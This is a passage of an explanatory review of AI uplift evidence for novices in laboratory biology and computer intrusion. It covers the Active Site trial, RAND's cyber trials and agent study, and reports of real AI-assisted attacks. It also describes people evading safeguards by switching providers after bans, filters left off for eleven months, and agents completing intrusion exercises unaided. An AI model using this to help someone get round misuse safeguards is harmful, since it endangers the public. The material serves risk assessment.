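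The other 17 had the right pieces and method but still failed. Wrong choices therefore explain many of the failures on this task, but difficult handling is also a substantial cause.

### How far the recount supports the conclusion

Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the 41% is an upper estimate, because nobody knows how the people who chose the wrong materials would have done with the right ones. Those who chose correctly may have been more capable or more careful, which would also have helped them in the laboratory. The sample is also small, with 12 successes among 29 people, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

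By a rough calculation, correct advice might have produced anything from a modest gain to a large one on this task. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people with models (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. If the 31 who had chosen wrongly had succeeded only half as often as the others, the figure would have been 24%.

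Classifying people by their last attempt may also exaggerate the role of wrong choices. Someone could have chosen the right pieces at first, failed through poor handling, blamed the choice and switched to other pieces. The recount would include that person among those who chose wrongly. Comparing each person's first and last attempts would show how often this happened.

The figures also record what people did, which sometimes differed from what the models advised. Some people may have misread or ignored good advice. The transcripts show that the models often made errors, so bad advice probably caused many of the wrong choices, but the recount does not show how many.

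The recount's largest gap is that it leaves out the internet-only comparison group. People in that group also had to choose pieces and a method, and slightly more of them completed the task. If they chose wrongly just as often, the models merely failed to help, but if they chose wrongly less often, the models may have made people's choices worse. The original finding that both groups requested the right materials about equally often can't settle this, because it used the lenient counting method that the recount corrected. Someone would need to review the internet-only group's notebooks in the same way as the recount.

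The recount also covers only the DNA task, one of the three core tasks. The models did worst on that task, so their errors there may not explain why they helped so little with producing the virus.

### Poor questions and more forgiving models

A third explanation is that the models could have helped more if novices had asked better questions. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmark questions, unlike novices' questions, come from experts who use the right technical terms. Participants' use of the models also ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) over the whole trial.

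METR adds that other companies can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. A trial that begins soon after a model's release may therefore miss help that people will get from the model later.

The evidence that poor questions held people back is indirect. Participants who used the models more were not significantly better at growing cells, and those with more experience with language models did not gain significantly more from access to them. However, neither use nor experience measures the quality of a person's questions. Someone can send hundreds of vague messages, and years of using a chatbot to write emails may not teach them how to describe a failed experiment.

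The effects of poor questions and wrong advice are also hard to separate, because some models handle vague questions better than others. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much worse than 2026 models do, and made several serious mistakes that the newer models do not make. If one model answers a vague question wrongly and another answers it correctly, the error is partly due to the first model. Novices may therefore get better results from newer models without asking better questions.

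That makes a larger effect likely in a new trial, but it does not show how large the effect would be. Testing a newer model on old prompts shows only how it answers those prompts. A participant who received a better first answer would have written different messages afterwards. People must also accept good advice, which some of the novices who answered biology questions did not do, and then carry it out.

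### The dispute over inexperience as a barrier

Jia and colleagues at SecureBio argue that if better advice can overcome much of the difficulty, a lack of laboratory experience offers less protection against misuse than many people assume. They distinguish between skills that people often group together. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure in the right order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions, or to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented, can take years.

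They accept that a lack of expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but they claim that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills, which many people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. Amateurs also learn these skills in community laboratories and at home.

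These figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but students usually have teachers and a working laboratory, which someone acting in secret might not have. The learning times are estimates by scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not measurements. The trial supports the shorter estimates, since most participants learned to measure liquids and grow cells within weeks. It provides little evidence about the longer ones, because 156 hours is only about four weeks of full-time work.

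Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can put into words the knowledge a person needs to succeed at a technical project, including much that people regard as tacit. Their evidence includes conversations in which three 2024 models gave accurate guidance on a difficult virology task. They also cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive.

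Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. The conversations show that models can describe the work, but not that a novice could follow the description. The Norwegian case shows that one determined person mastered difficult practical chemistry. It does not show how many others tried and failed, or whether work with living cells allows as much room for error as chemistry does.

The best published case for the opposite view comes from the history of weapons programmes. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, describes two Soviet weapons that one institute designed and other facilities had to produce. The facilities received detailed protocols and samples but could not produce the weapons until the original scientists came to help. One facility took five years. The scientists filled the gaps in its staff's knowledge, but adapting the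 process to the site still took three years of experiments.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws several lessons from this. Instructions leave out things their authors do without noticing, and they need changes wherever the equipment, materials or staff differ. Some knowledge is spread across a team, so no individual has all of it and it is lost when the members separate. Such knowledge is especially hard to build in secret programmes, because the measures that hide them from outsiders also hinder learning. A weapon also needs much more than a biological agent, and each further stage requires different skills.

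Olvera also cites Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult that had trained specialists but failed in a biological attack because its members lacked experience with the particular work. A reader with laboratory experience replied that the cult was unusually incompetent and that Olvera exaggerated how delicate most laboratory work is. Both points are fair. One group's failure, like one extremist's success, is weak evidence about what others would do.

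The Soviet cases are good evidence that documents alone were not enough for skilled staff to transfer an industrial process, but weaker evidence about language models, which can answer follow-up questions and suggest changes for local conditions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a novice cannot tell whether those suggestions are right. The recount supports this, since many participants took the wrong pieces into the laboratory. But this obstacle to novices depends partly on the model's mistakes, and will weaken as models make fewer of them.

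The two sides disagree more about what an attacker must do than about tacit knowledge. Jia and colleagues consider the simplest route to a dangerous outcome, for which basic skills might be enough, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers a whole weapons programme, which needs many kinds of expertise to work together. A trial of separate laboratory tasks can show how fast novices acquire basic skills, but not which description fits a real attacker.

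### What automated laboratories change

Automation could let people run experiments without learning to handle the materials. In November 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a description of AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments. According to *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (roughly "AI-native laboratory AutoDNA unveiled"; 江, 2026), different agents search the literature, choose materials, design the procedure, write code for the instruments and analyse the results. The agents decide when to use each instrument by referring to a plain-language description of what it can do. In one demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital information in DNA and recovered it accurately after 11,382 hardware operations.

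The person requesting an experiment needs little manual skill, but the laboratory still depends on people who have it. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people built and configured AutoDNA, prepared its materials, restocked it, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not the living cells that participants had to grow in the Active Site trial. The demonstrations also did not test whether novices could use the system for dangerous work or how much it would help them.

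Existing automated laboratories do not adapt easily to new work either. Olvera says experts must recalibrate them for each new workflow, though even the most sceptical specialists Olvera interviewed expected general-purpose robots to make such expertise easier to transfer eventually. Claims of full autonomy also need checking. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a 2023 paper which reported that a laboratory called A-Lab had made dozens of new materials by itself. The paper was corrected after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

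Automation can remove handling errors. AutoDNA also tests its instrument code in a simulation, which may catch an attempt to measure a sample before it is in place. But automation does not correct a bad plan, so wrong advice may matter more, relative to handling, as laboratories automate, although quick and cheap repetition would also make errors easier to find.

An automated laboratory also lets its owners refuse dangerous requests. Turner recommends that they screen proposed experiments, control access and record who authorised the work. The simulation does not screen experiments for danger, because code that runs safely on the instruments can still carry out a dangerous experiment. Screening protects only laboratories whose owners use it.

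### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could compare the explanations directly by randomly assigning novices to four groups that receive different kinds of help with the same harmless task.

| Help the group receives | What a higher success rate would suggest |
|---|---|
| A model, used freely | Baseline for the other groups |
| The same model, with a skilled prompter who knows no biology | Novices had asked poorly |
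| A written plan that experts have checked | The model's advice, or the way novices sought it, had held them back |
| The checked plan and a teacher in the laboratory | Novices had lacked practical know-how |

If the checked plan helped much more than the skilled prompter did, the main problem would be the model's advice, not the novices' questions. If the plan made little difference but the teacher made a large one, the novices' lack of tacit knowledge would be the better explanation. A fifth group with a newer model would show how much of the problem better models had already solved.

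Such a trial would need about 440 people, 110 in each of the four groups, to detect a rise in success from 16% to 32% with 80% power. A simpler study could give about 80 novices the right pieces and method for the DNA task, then count how many completed it. If the true rate were 41%, the study would estimate it to within about 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from 21%. Because everyone would start with the right pieces and method, the result would not depend on who had been able to choose them.

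## Novices and computer intrusion

Researchers can test computer intrusion from start to finish without harming anyone, by having participants attack a practice computer. In biology, they have to rely on written plans or proxy tasks. Researchers can tell from instruments or logs whether an attack worked, so the result depends little on graders' opinions. Real intrusions are also common, so the trials can be compared with observed cases.

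### Meta's experiment with its own staff

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment at Meta, which develops the Llama models. Of the 62 employees who took part, 31 were experts in attacking computer systems. The other 31 counted as novices, but they had technical backgrounds and knew how to use a command line.

Each person spent an hour attacking one practice computer with only a search engine, then an hour attacking another with a search engine and Llama 3 405B, which ran without moderation. The researchers divided each attack into four phases, from surveying the target to gaining full control of it, and checked people's progress against transcripts of their commands.

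The novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, out of a possible 124 each time. This 22% increase amounts to about one extra phase for every four or five people. It could easily be due to chance (P = 0.34, in a test that also took account of speed). No novice completed all four phases in either hour. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model (P = 0.75).

Even the small gain is hard to interpret because everyone worked without the model first. The researchers randomised only the order of the practice computers. Novices may have done better with the model because they had already practised for an hour. They may also have run short of time if a session overran, or been reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers, and either would have hidden some of the model's benefit.

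Of the 31 novices, 22 said they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model. But across the experiment, participants' ratings of the model had almost no correlation with how much faster they had worked.

### RAND's trial with 2025 models

The UK's AI Security Institute later commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial, which Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted security exercises. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI. The researchers compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in security.

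The exercises included three attack chains, each representing a complete operation. Access to AI generally did not significantly change how many people completed them. The harder chains produced a floor effect, since almost nobody completed them with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

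Aguirre and colleagues see a possible sign of skill levelling in this difference, but the evidence is weak. If about half the participants were novices, each group had about 40 of them, and the 95% confidence interval for their gain would extend roughly 20 points either way. The interval for the difference between novices and technical participants would be even wider. The trial is therefore consistent with either a large benefit to novices or no benefit.

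Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift and think the models gave people basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. The models in the Active Site trial also seemed to help mainly with getting started. Such help could lead more people to persist with an attack, even if most still fail. The researchers advise companies' security teams to prepare for more persistent attackers.

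Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast. Neither result was statistically significant. Both also leave out everyone who failed, so if AI enabled some slow workers to finish, their times would make AI look less helpful than it was.

Refusals probably reduced the benefit, as in RAND's study of written plans. Half of the people with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages.

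### Competitions and a case study

AI users had a clearer lead in a 72-hour contest run by Hack The Box, a company that hosts security exercises. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46% of 958 teams without AI. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. According to Hack The Box, AI teams in the top 5% solved 1.69 times as many challenges as human teams. However, the best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

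This also looks like skill levelling, but the teams chose whether to use AI. People who can set up an agent for a contest may know more about computers than casual entrants do. A low-ranked team may include experienced people who had little time to compete.

In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a researcher with no hacking experience used a set of AI agents on five competition challenges and solved four. Only one of four surveyed competitors had solved the remaining challenge. The researcher was a systems engineer and did not attempt comparable challenges without AI, so the case does not measure uplift.

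### When an agent does the task

RAND reused its exercises in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), giving them to a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 instead of to recruited participants. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that almost no one in the trial had solved, though participants had eight hours. The total cost was less than $20. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process stalled.

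The two RAND studies tested different kinds of help. In the trial, people asked a chatbot for advice and then had to understand it, follow it and work out what had gone wrong. The value of this kind of assistance depends on the user. In the later study, the researchers delegated the task to an agent, which planned the work, carried it out and responded to the results.

When a novice delegates an intrusion to an AI agent, little human performance is left to measure. If the agent succeeds where the novice would have failed alone, the uplift is real and may be very large. But if nearly everyone who can start the agent gets the same result, researchers would learn little more from a trial with hundreds of people than from testing the agent alone. People would still differ in whether they can install the agent, what they ask it to do and how they respond when it stops or refuses.

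Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install the agent could now solve these exercises. This is plausible because the prompts were simple. The novices answering biology questions also seem to have overruled good decisions, and a person who leaves the work to an agent has fewer chances to do that. But the researchers ran the agent themselves, so they did not test whether novices could solve the exercises with it. They also saw one model use progress that another had left on a target, so some of the reported times and costs may be too low.

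The contrast with the trial does not show how much delegation contributed, because the models were also newer. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning novices to use the same 2026 model as either a chatbot or an agent. If both groups did well, better models would be the main explanation. If only the group with the agent did well, the difficulty would have been in carrying out the advice.

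Agents may also let people substitute money for skill. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models attacked simulated networks, one of which required 32 steps. Raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59%, and required no particular technical knowledge from the operator. Agents have since improved. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that by December 2026 two models had solved AISI's hardest test network, which had no deliberately planted flaw.

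RAND's exercises had no defenders trying to detect and stop the intruder. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders, partly because AI may help them as well. For now, the results are most relevant to poorly maintained systems that nobody is watching.

### Reports of real attacks

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that technical skill no longer separates low-risk users from high-risk ones, and that how people organise AI to carry out an operation ("orchestration") now matters more. If so, someone with little technical skill can be among the more dangerous users.

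Anthropic has to infer users' own skill largely from what they do with its models. An expert in a hurry may ask a basic question, and a beginner may paste in technical text written by someone else. When an agent does most of the work, it is even harder to tell from the records what the user could have done alone. The accounts are also a biased sample, because they include only people caught by Anthropic's automated checks and investigators. They leave out people who disguised their aims well, used other companies' models or ran a downloaded one. If novices are more careless than experts, they will be overrepresented.

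Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had forecast that AI tools would very probably enable a wider range of attackers to break into computers. In November 2026 it published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency found that agents made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but exploited no new weaknesses. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

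The NCSC's account is good evidence that attackers now delegate work to agents in real attacks. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the same trend. The NCSC's account does not show that most of these attackers are novices. The agency compared agents with human attackers who lacked them, not novices with and without AI. Martin also mentions an FBI warning that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent of these systems. In a separate post quoted by The Record, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, attributed the growing risk to AI use by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals".

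Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold between September and early October.

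The figures count breach reports, so one attack on a cloud provider may be counted several times if each affected company files a report. Companies must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, but it may have happened much earlier. The figures also exclude breaches at financial and telecommunications firms. *Double Trouble* says only that AI is "thought" to have helped with many of the breaches, and the total does not show how many.

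### Who is behind a rise in attacks

Even if AI caused the whole increase, the number of attacks would not show whether novices were responsible. Suppose 100 practised criminals each carry out 10 attacks a month, or 1,000 in total. If AI agents let each of them carry out 50, the total would rise to 5,000. It would also rise to 5,000 if the criminals continued at their old rate and agents enabled 400 novices to carry out 10 attacks each.

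Changes in detection can also distort the trend. The NCSC says current agents are easy to detect, so defenders may notice a larger share of attacks by agents than of attacks by careful human intruders. If agents become stealthier, detected attacks could fall while actual attacks rise. Publicity may also lead companies to look harder for breaches and to suspect AI more readily when they find one.

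On 3 November, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a marked rise that had begun in September. Investigators may need weeks to recognise a pattern, so a lack of reported increases is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

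Better records could help identify which attackers benefit from AI. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links misuse of AI models to malicious activity online. Such a database would be more informative about novices if investigators also recorded what identified attackers could do before they used AI. Police probably catch beginners more easily than professionals, so novices' share of those caught would overstate their share of all attackers. A rise in that share over time would be more informative, provided that police had not changed whom they pursued.

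## What the trials imply about harmful use

Researchers can check trials of computer intrusion against real attacks, but they have little to check the biology trials against. Terrorists have rarely used biological or chemical weapons, and those attacks caused limited casualties, as Anthropic notes in its February 2026 risk report. Inferring a danger from the biology trials therefore requires several premises, and the trials directly test only the first.

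1. Language models raise novices' performance on harmless proxy tasks.
2. Harmful tasks call for the same skills.
3. The help remains available after developers add safeguards.
4. The models help with the step that stops people from succeeding.
5. Some of the people who gain the ability would try to cause harm.

If all five premises are true, access to models makes a successful attack more likely. The added danger could still be small, because each effect may be slight.

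### Gains on proxy tasks

The evidence that models help novices is strongest for work at a computer. Zhang and colleagues reported a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy for novices who used models (best read as an odds ratio), and these novices outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts also took.

The main contrary evidence is the Active Site trial, in which access to models did not increase the share of novices who completed the core laboratory tasks. But the results don't rule out a doubling of the success rate, and participants with models seem to have got somewhat further than those without. The models tested are also more than a year old. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that AI gives people real uplift, mainly on digital tasks. That is a fair reading, so the argument's premise is well supported for written work but much weaker for laboratory work.

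### From proxy tasks to harmful ones

Active Site chose tasks that resemble parts of the work of making a virus. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of 77 forecasters about the trial. Most of the forecasters thought that success at the trial's tasks would correlate strongly with the ability to complete the whole process over several months.

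The participants had a working laboratory and materials, and they did the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to find premises, obtain supplies without attracting attention, and make each stage work with whatever the previous stage produced. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that their participants could have set up a working laboratory or finished a complete project without more expertise or resources.

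These omissions make the trial's success rates a poor guide to how often an attacker would succeed. Both groups had the same laboratory, so it is unclear from the omissions alone whether the trial overstates or understates uplift. It overstates the models' value to an attacker if they help people less with obtaining supplies than with experiments, and understates that value if they help more.

A trial also limits participants to the route that the researchers have equipped, whereas attackers can choose one that suits their skills. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on others. The same interviewee suggested asking specialists and decision-makers, before a trial starts, how good the proxy is and what each possible result would imply. This would at least stop people from dismissing the proxy as a bad one only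 after seeing an unwelcome result.

### What safeguards leave

Active Site and Anthropic ran their trials with some or all of the models' safeguards removed, so their results show what a model could provide, which may be more than an ordinary user can get. Zhang and colleagues offer better evidence that users can get help despite safeguards, since almost nine in ten of their assisted participants gave no sign that safeguards had hindered them. But those participants were answering test questions, and Anthropic has since launched models with stronger biological safeguards.

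Anthropic expects that a non-expert attempting a harmful project would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a filter that works most of the time could still make it fail. The company says it isn't sure of this. Someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which filters limited a researcher with a worrying project to the company's weakest models, which Anthropic thinks gave mainly clerical help. In another case, users of a service could turn to a competitor's model for requests Claude would have refused, and the service's operator regained access within days of a ban. One company's safeguards may therefore reduce the help its own models give more than they reduce the help a person can find.

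Safeguards can also fail through a company's own mistakes. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's biological filters did not run on its human-feedback platforms for eleven months, during which roughly 50,000 people had access. The company's review found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic has nevertheless since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

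The premise is easier to defend for models that anyone can download, because their developers cannot filter what people do with the copies. If downloadable models keep catching up with the best closed ones, a trial of an unrestricted closed model also gives some warning of what the public will be able to use later.

### The step that holds people back

A model can help a lot with one part of a project but barely change the outcome if people get stuck on another part. Software development is an ordinary example. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier.

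Developers who had adopted every generation of tools made 180% more commits (saved batches of code changes). But the number of projects they worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but people's total use of new apps did not rise.

Comparing 180% with 30% is slightly unfair. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, explains that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work unsupervised, because such agents cannot release software directly. Without those agents, the gain in commits was 140%. The developers also chose whether to adopt the tools, so the estimates depend on the quality of the matching. Even so, a large gain in writing code led to a much smaller gain in finished software.

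Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do themselves, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before, X, with human effort, H. A standard function of this kind is

Y = [a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the output of the stage and *a* is the weight on X. The exponent ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose *a* is one half (an invented value) and X and H both start at 1. Doubling X then raises Y by 21%, and no increase in X alone can raise Y by more than 26%.

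Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a lack of practical skill stops novices. If so, better written advice would have a limited effect on biological misuse. Brent and McKelvey reply that safety assessments that rely on this barrier may create a false sense of security. The recount of Active Site's DNA task supports neither side completely, since some people failed after choosing the right materials and others because they chose the wrong ones. A better model could help the second group directly.

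The software parallel is limited because an attacker needs only one success, whereas a software company needs steady output. Suppose 10 of 100 people pass the first stage of a project without a model, and 5 of those 10 also pass the second. With a model, 40 people pass the first stage. If the 30 additional people are as capable as the original 10, 20 people finish, which is still a fourfold gain. If only one in ten of the additional people passes the second stage, 8 people finish, a 1.6-fold gain.

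Help at one stage is therefore worth less when the people who need it tend to fail at later stages too. Failure at later stages seems likely for novices, who lack many skills, and less likely for a trained biologist with one gap in knowledge.

Small gains can also build up if a model helps at every stage. Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical laboratory task by 1.42. Over five independent tasks, that would multiply the chance of completing all five by almost six. The trial showed no sign of this over its three core tasks, but it did not include a longer sequence.

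### Who would try

Some people would undoubtedly try to use foundation models to cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, according to which several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Groups outside government, including the cult Aum Shinrikyo, have also tried to develop such weapons. But these examples mostly involve organised people with training and money, so they provide little evidence about untrained people acting alone.

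The five biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved working scientists, and the company does not assert that any of them intended harm. It also says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat aided by Claude. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

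If attacks are rare because few people want to commit them, better advice will change little. But some people may want to commit them and be put off by the difficulty, and attempts would increase if the work seemed easier to them. Nobody knows how many such people there are. Their decision would depend on how much they expect a model to help, which can differ from how much it does help. In the Active Site trial, people without models became more convinced over the weeks that models would have helped them. Models could therefore lead more people to attempt attacks, even if they do little to help those attempts succeed.

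In an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 national security specialists, 70% said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). They thought the main threat was that AI would lower the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. These are informed opinions, not measurements, but decisions about rare events often have to rely on such opinions. Anthropic argues that even a modest increase in risk deserves high priority, because defences against biological attacks are hard to build and an attack might come without warning.

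### Averages and exceptional people

Decisions about misuse often depend on rare or hostile behaviour, as Paskov and colleagues point out, but a trial is designed to measure an average. If one novice in 1,000 could carry out a dangerous project with a model's help, a group of 77 people (the number who had models in the Active Site trial) would include no such novice about 93% of the time. The trial would then find no uplift on that project, despite the real danger.

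An average gain can also exaggerate the danger. Much of it may go to people who improve from very poor to poor but would still never come close to finishing. Or it may come from tasks that would not have stopped anyone making a serious attempt.

Paid volunteers differ from attackers in motive. Active Site's participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, but they earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study, not a reward for each task they mastered. Larger rewards for success would bring their motives a little closer to an attacker's. But an attacker has to work in secret, perhaps without colleagues, and may be much less stable or organised than the Boston undergraduates who took part.

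Attackers may also have more time than trial participants, though more time does not always mean more uplift. The table below uses a hypothetical example in which novices succeed in 2% of attempts without a model and 4% with one, assuming each attempt is independent.

| Attempts | Succeed without a model | Succeed with a model | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2.0 points | 2.0 |
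| 10 | 18.3% | 33.5% | 15.2 points | 1.8 |
| 100 | 86.7% | 98.3% | 11.6 points | 1.1 |

Someone who makes 100 attempts will probably succeed without a model, so the model mainly saves them time. A person who would otherwise give up after ten attempts gains more from it. An eight-week trial could therefore understate how much a model helps a fairly patient person and overstate how much an extremely persistent one depends on it.

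People also improve with practice, both at the work and at using models. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for a person who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed six months later. Another complained that people fail to distinguish how well users do with a model today from how well they would do after several years of learning to use it. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well users would do after that learning, which most trials don't measure.

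There is little evidence so far that the most capable novices gain the most from models. In the Active Site trial, people with higher reasoning scores were better at growing cells, but access to models did not help them noticeably more than it helped others (P = 0.90 for a difference in benefit). Prior biology experience made no clear difference to the benefit either (P = 0.27). These comparisons cover one task and a narrow range of experience, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Researchers could learn more by also reporting how far the few most successful participants in each group got.

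### What forecasters made of the laboratory trial

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey is the most direct attempt to turn a trial result into an estimate of risk. Before anyone knew the result, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts what share of novices would complete all three core tasks.

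| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Median prediction, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median prediction, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction, virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, the biosecurity experts came next and the virologists did worst. People who do laboratory work every day may forget how hard it was to learn. But the groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the order stayed the same more than 75% of the time, so this order is likely but not certain.

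The ranking also reflects how well each group predicted the success rates rather than the uplift. The virologists' medians imply that models would raise the success rate by 10 percentage points, or a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply a rise of 8 points, or a doubling. The virologists overestimated novices more than the other groups did, but it isn't clear that they overestimated the models' effect more.

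The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, meaning one that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's result, and the median was 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

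The shift is small compared with the disagreement among the forecasters. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the chance at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. The range was narrower in the second survey, but the respondents had seen one another's forecasts by then, so some may have moved towards the group's view rather than responding to the evidence.

Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters about a hypothetical rerun with 2026 models. If 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded with models, it was 1.3%. A straight line through the estimates for 5% and 25% reaches 0.2% when no novices succeed. This rough calculation suggests that the forecasters attributed most of the present risk to factors other than novices' laboratory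 skills, which makes sense because the question included accidents and trained attackers. It also explains why a fivefold increase in novices' success only about doubled the estimate.

The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median prediction for people with models was 7% in a 2026 rerun and 11% in a 2030 one. These predictions may be too low, since AI systems have improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected. The forecasters' low estimates are also compatible with the alarm among national security specialists. Someone who thinks AI has raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.3% can reasonably call the increase meaningful.

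### Whether experts matter more than novices

Some critics of the Active Site trial think it studied the wrong people. Trained biologists know what to ask, can recognise a bad answer and have the practical skills that novices lack. A model that supplies one missing piece of knowledge could therefore let them finish a project, even if a novice with the same model would still fail at several other points. If so, experts would benefit from a dangerous model before novices did, and a developer who waited for novices to succeed would notice the danger too late.

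Past cases give this view some support. Aum Shinrikyo had trained specialists, and US investigators blamed a government biodefence researcher for the fatal 2001 biological attacks by post. The scientists in Anthropic's recent cases were not novices either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says that organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can turn information into action more easily than a lone actor can. It also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices.

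According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known weapons. Its assessment therefore now focuses on whether models can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work.

But experts do not always gain first. The best customer-support workers gained nothing measurable from an assistant that helped beginners a great deal, because it offered little they did not already know. Experts benefit early only if the model provides useful knowledge they lack or saves them a lot of time.

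The main reason to study novices is that they far outnumber trained people. Suppose that a country has 1 million people with relevant training and 200 million without, and that the same tiny share of each group wants to cause mass harm. Untrained attackers would then outnumber trained ones by 200 to 1, and would carry out more successful attacks unless trained attackers were at least 200 times as likely to succeed. Today trained attackers may well have that large an advantage. A model that gave novices even a small chance of success could make them the source of most successful attacks, and only trials with novices would detect the change.

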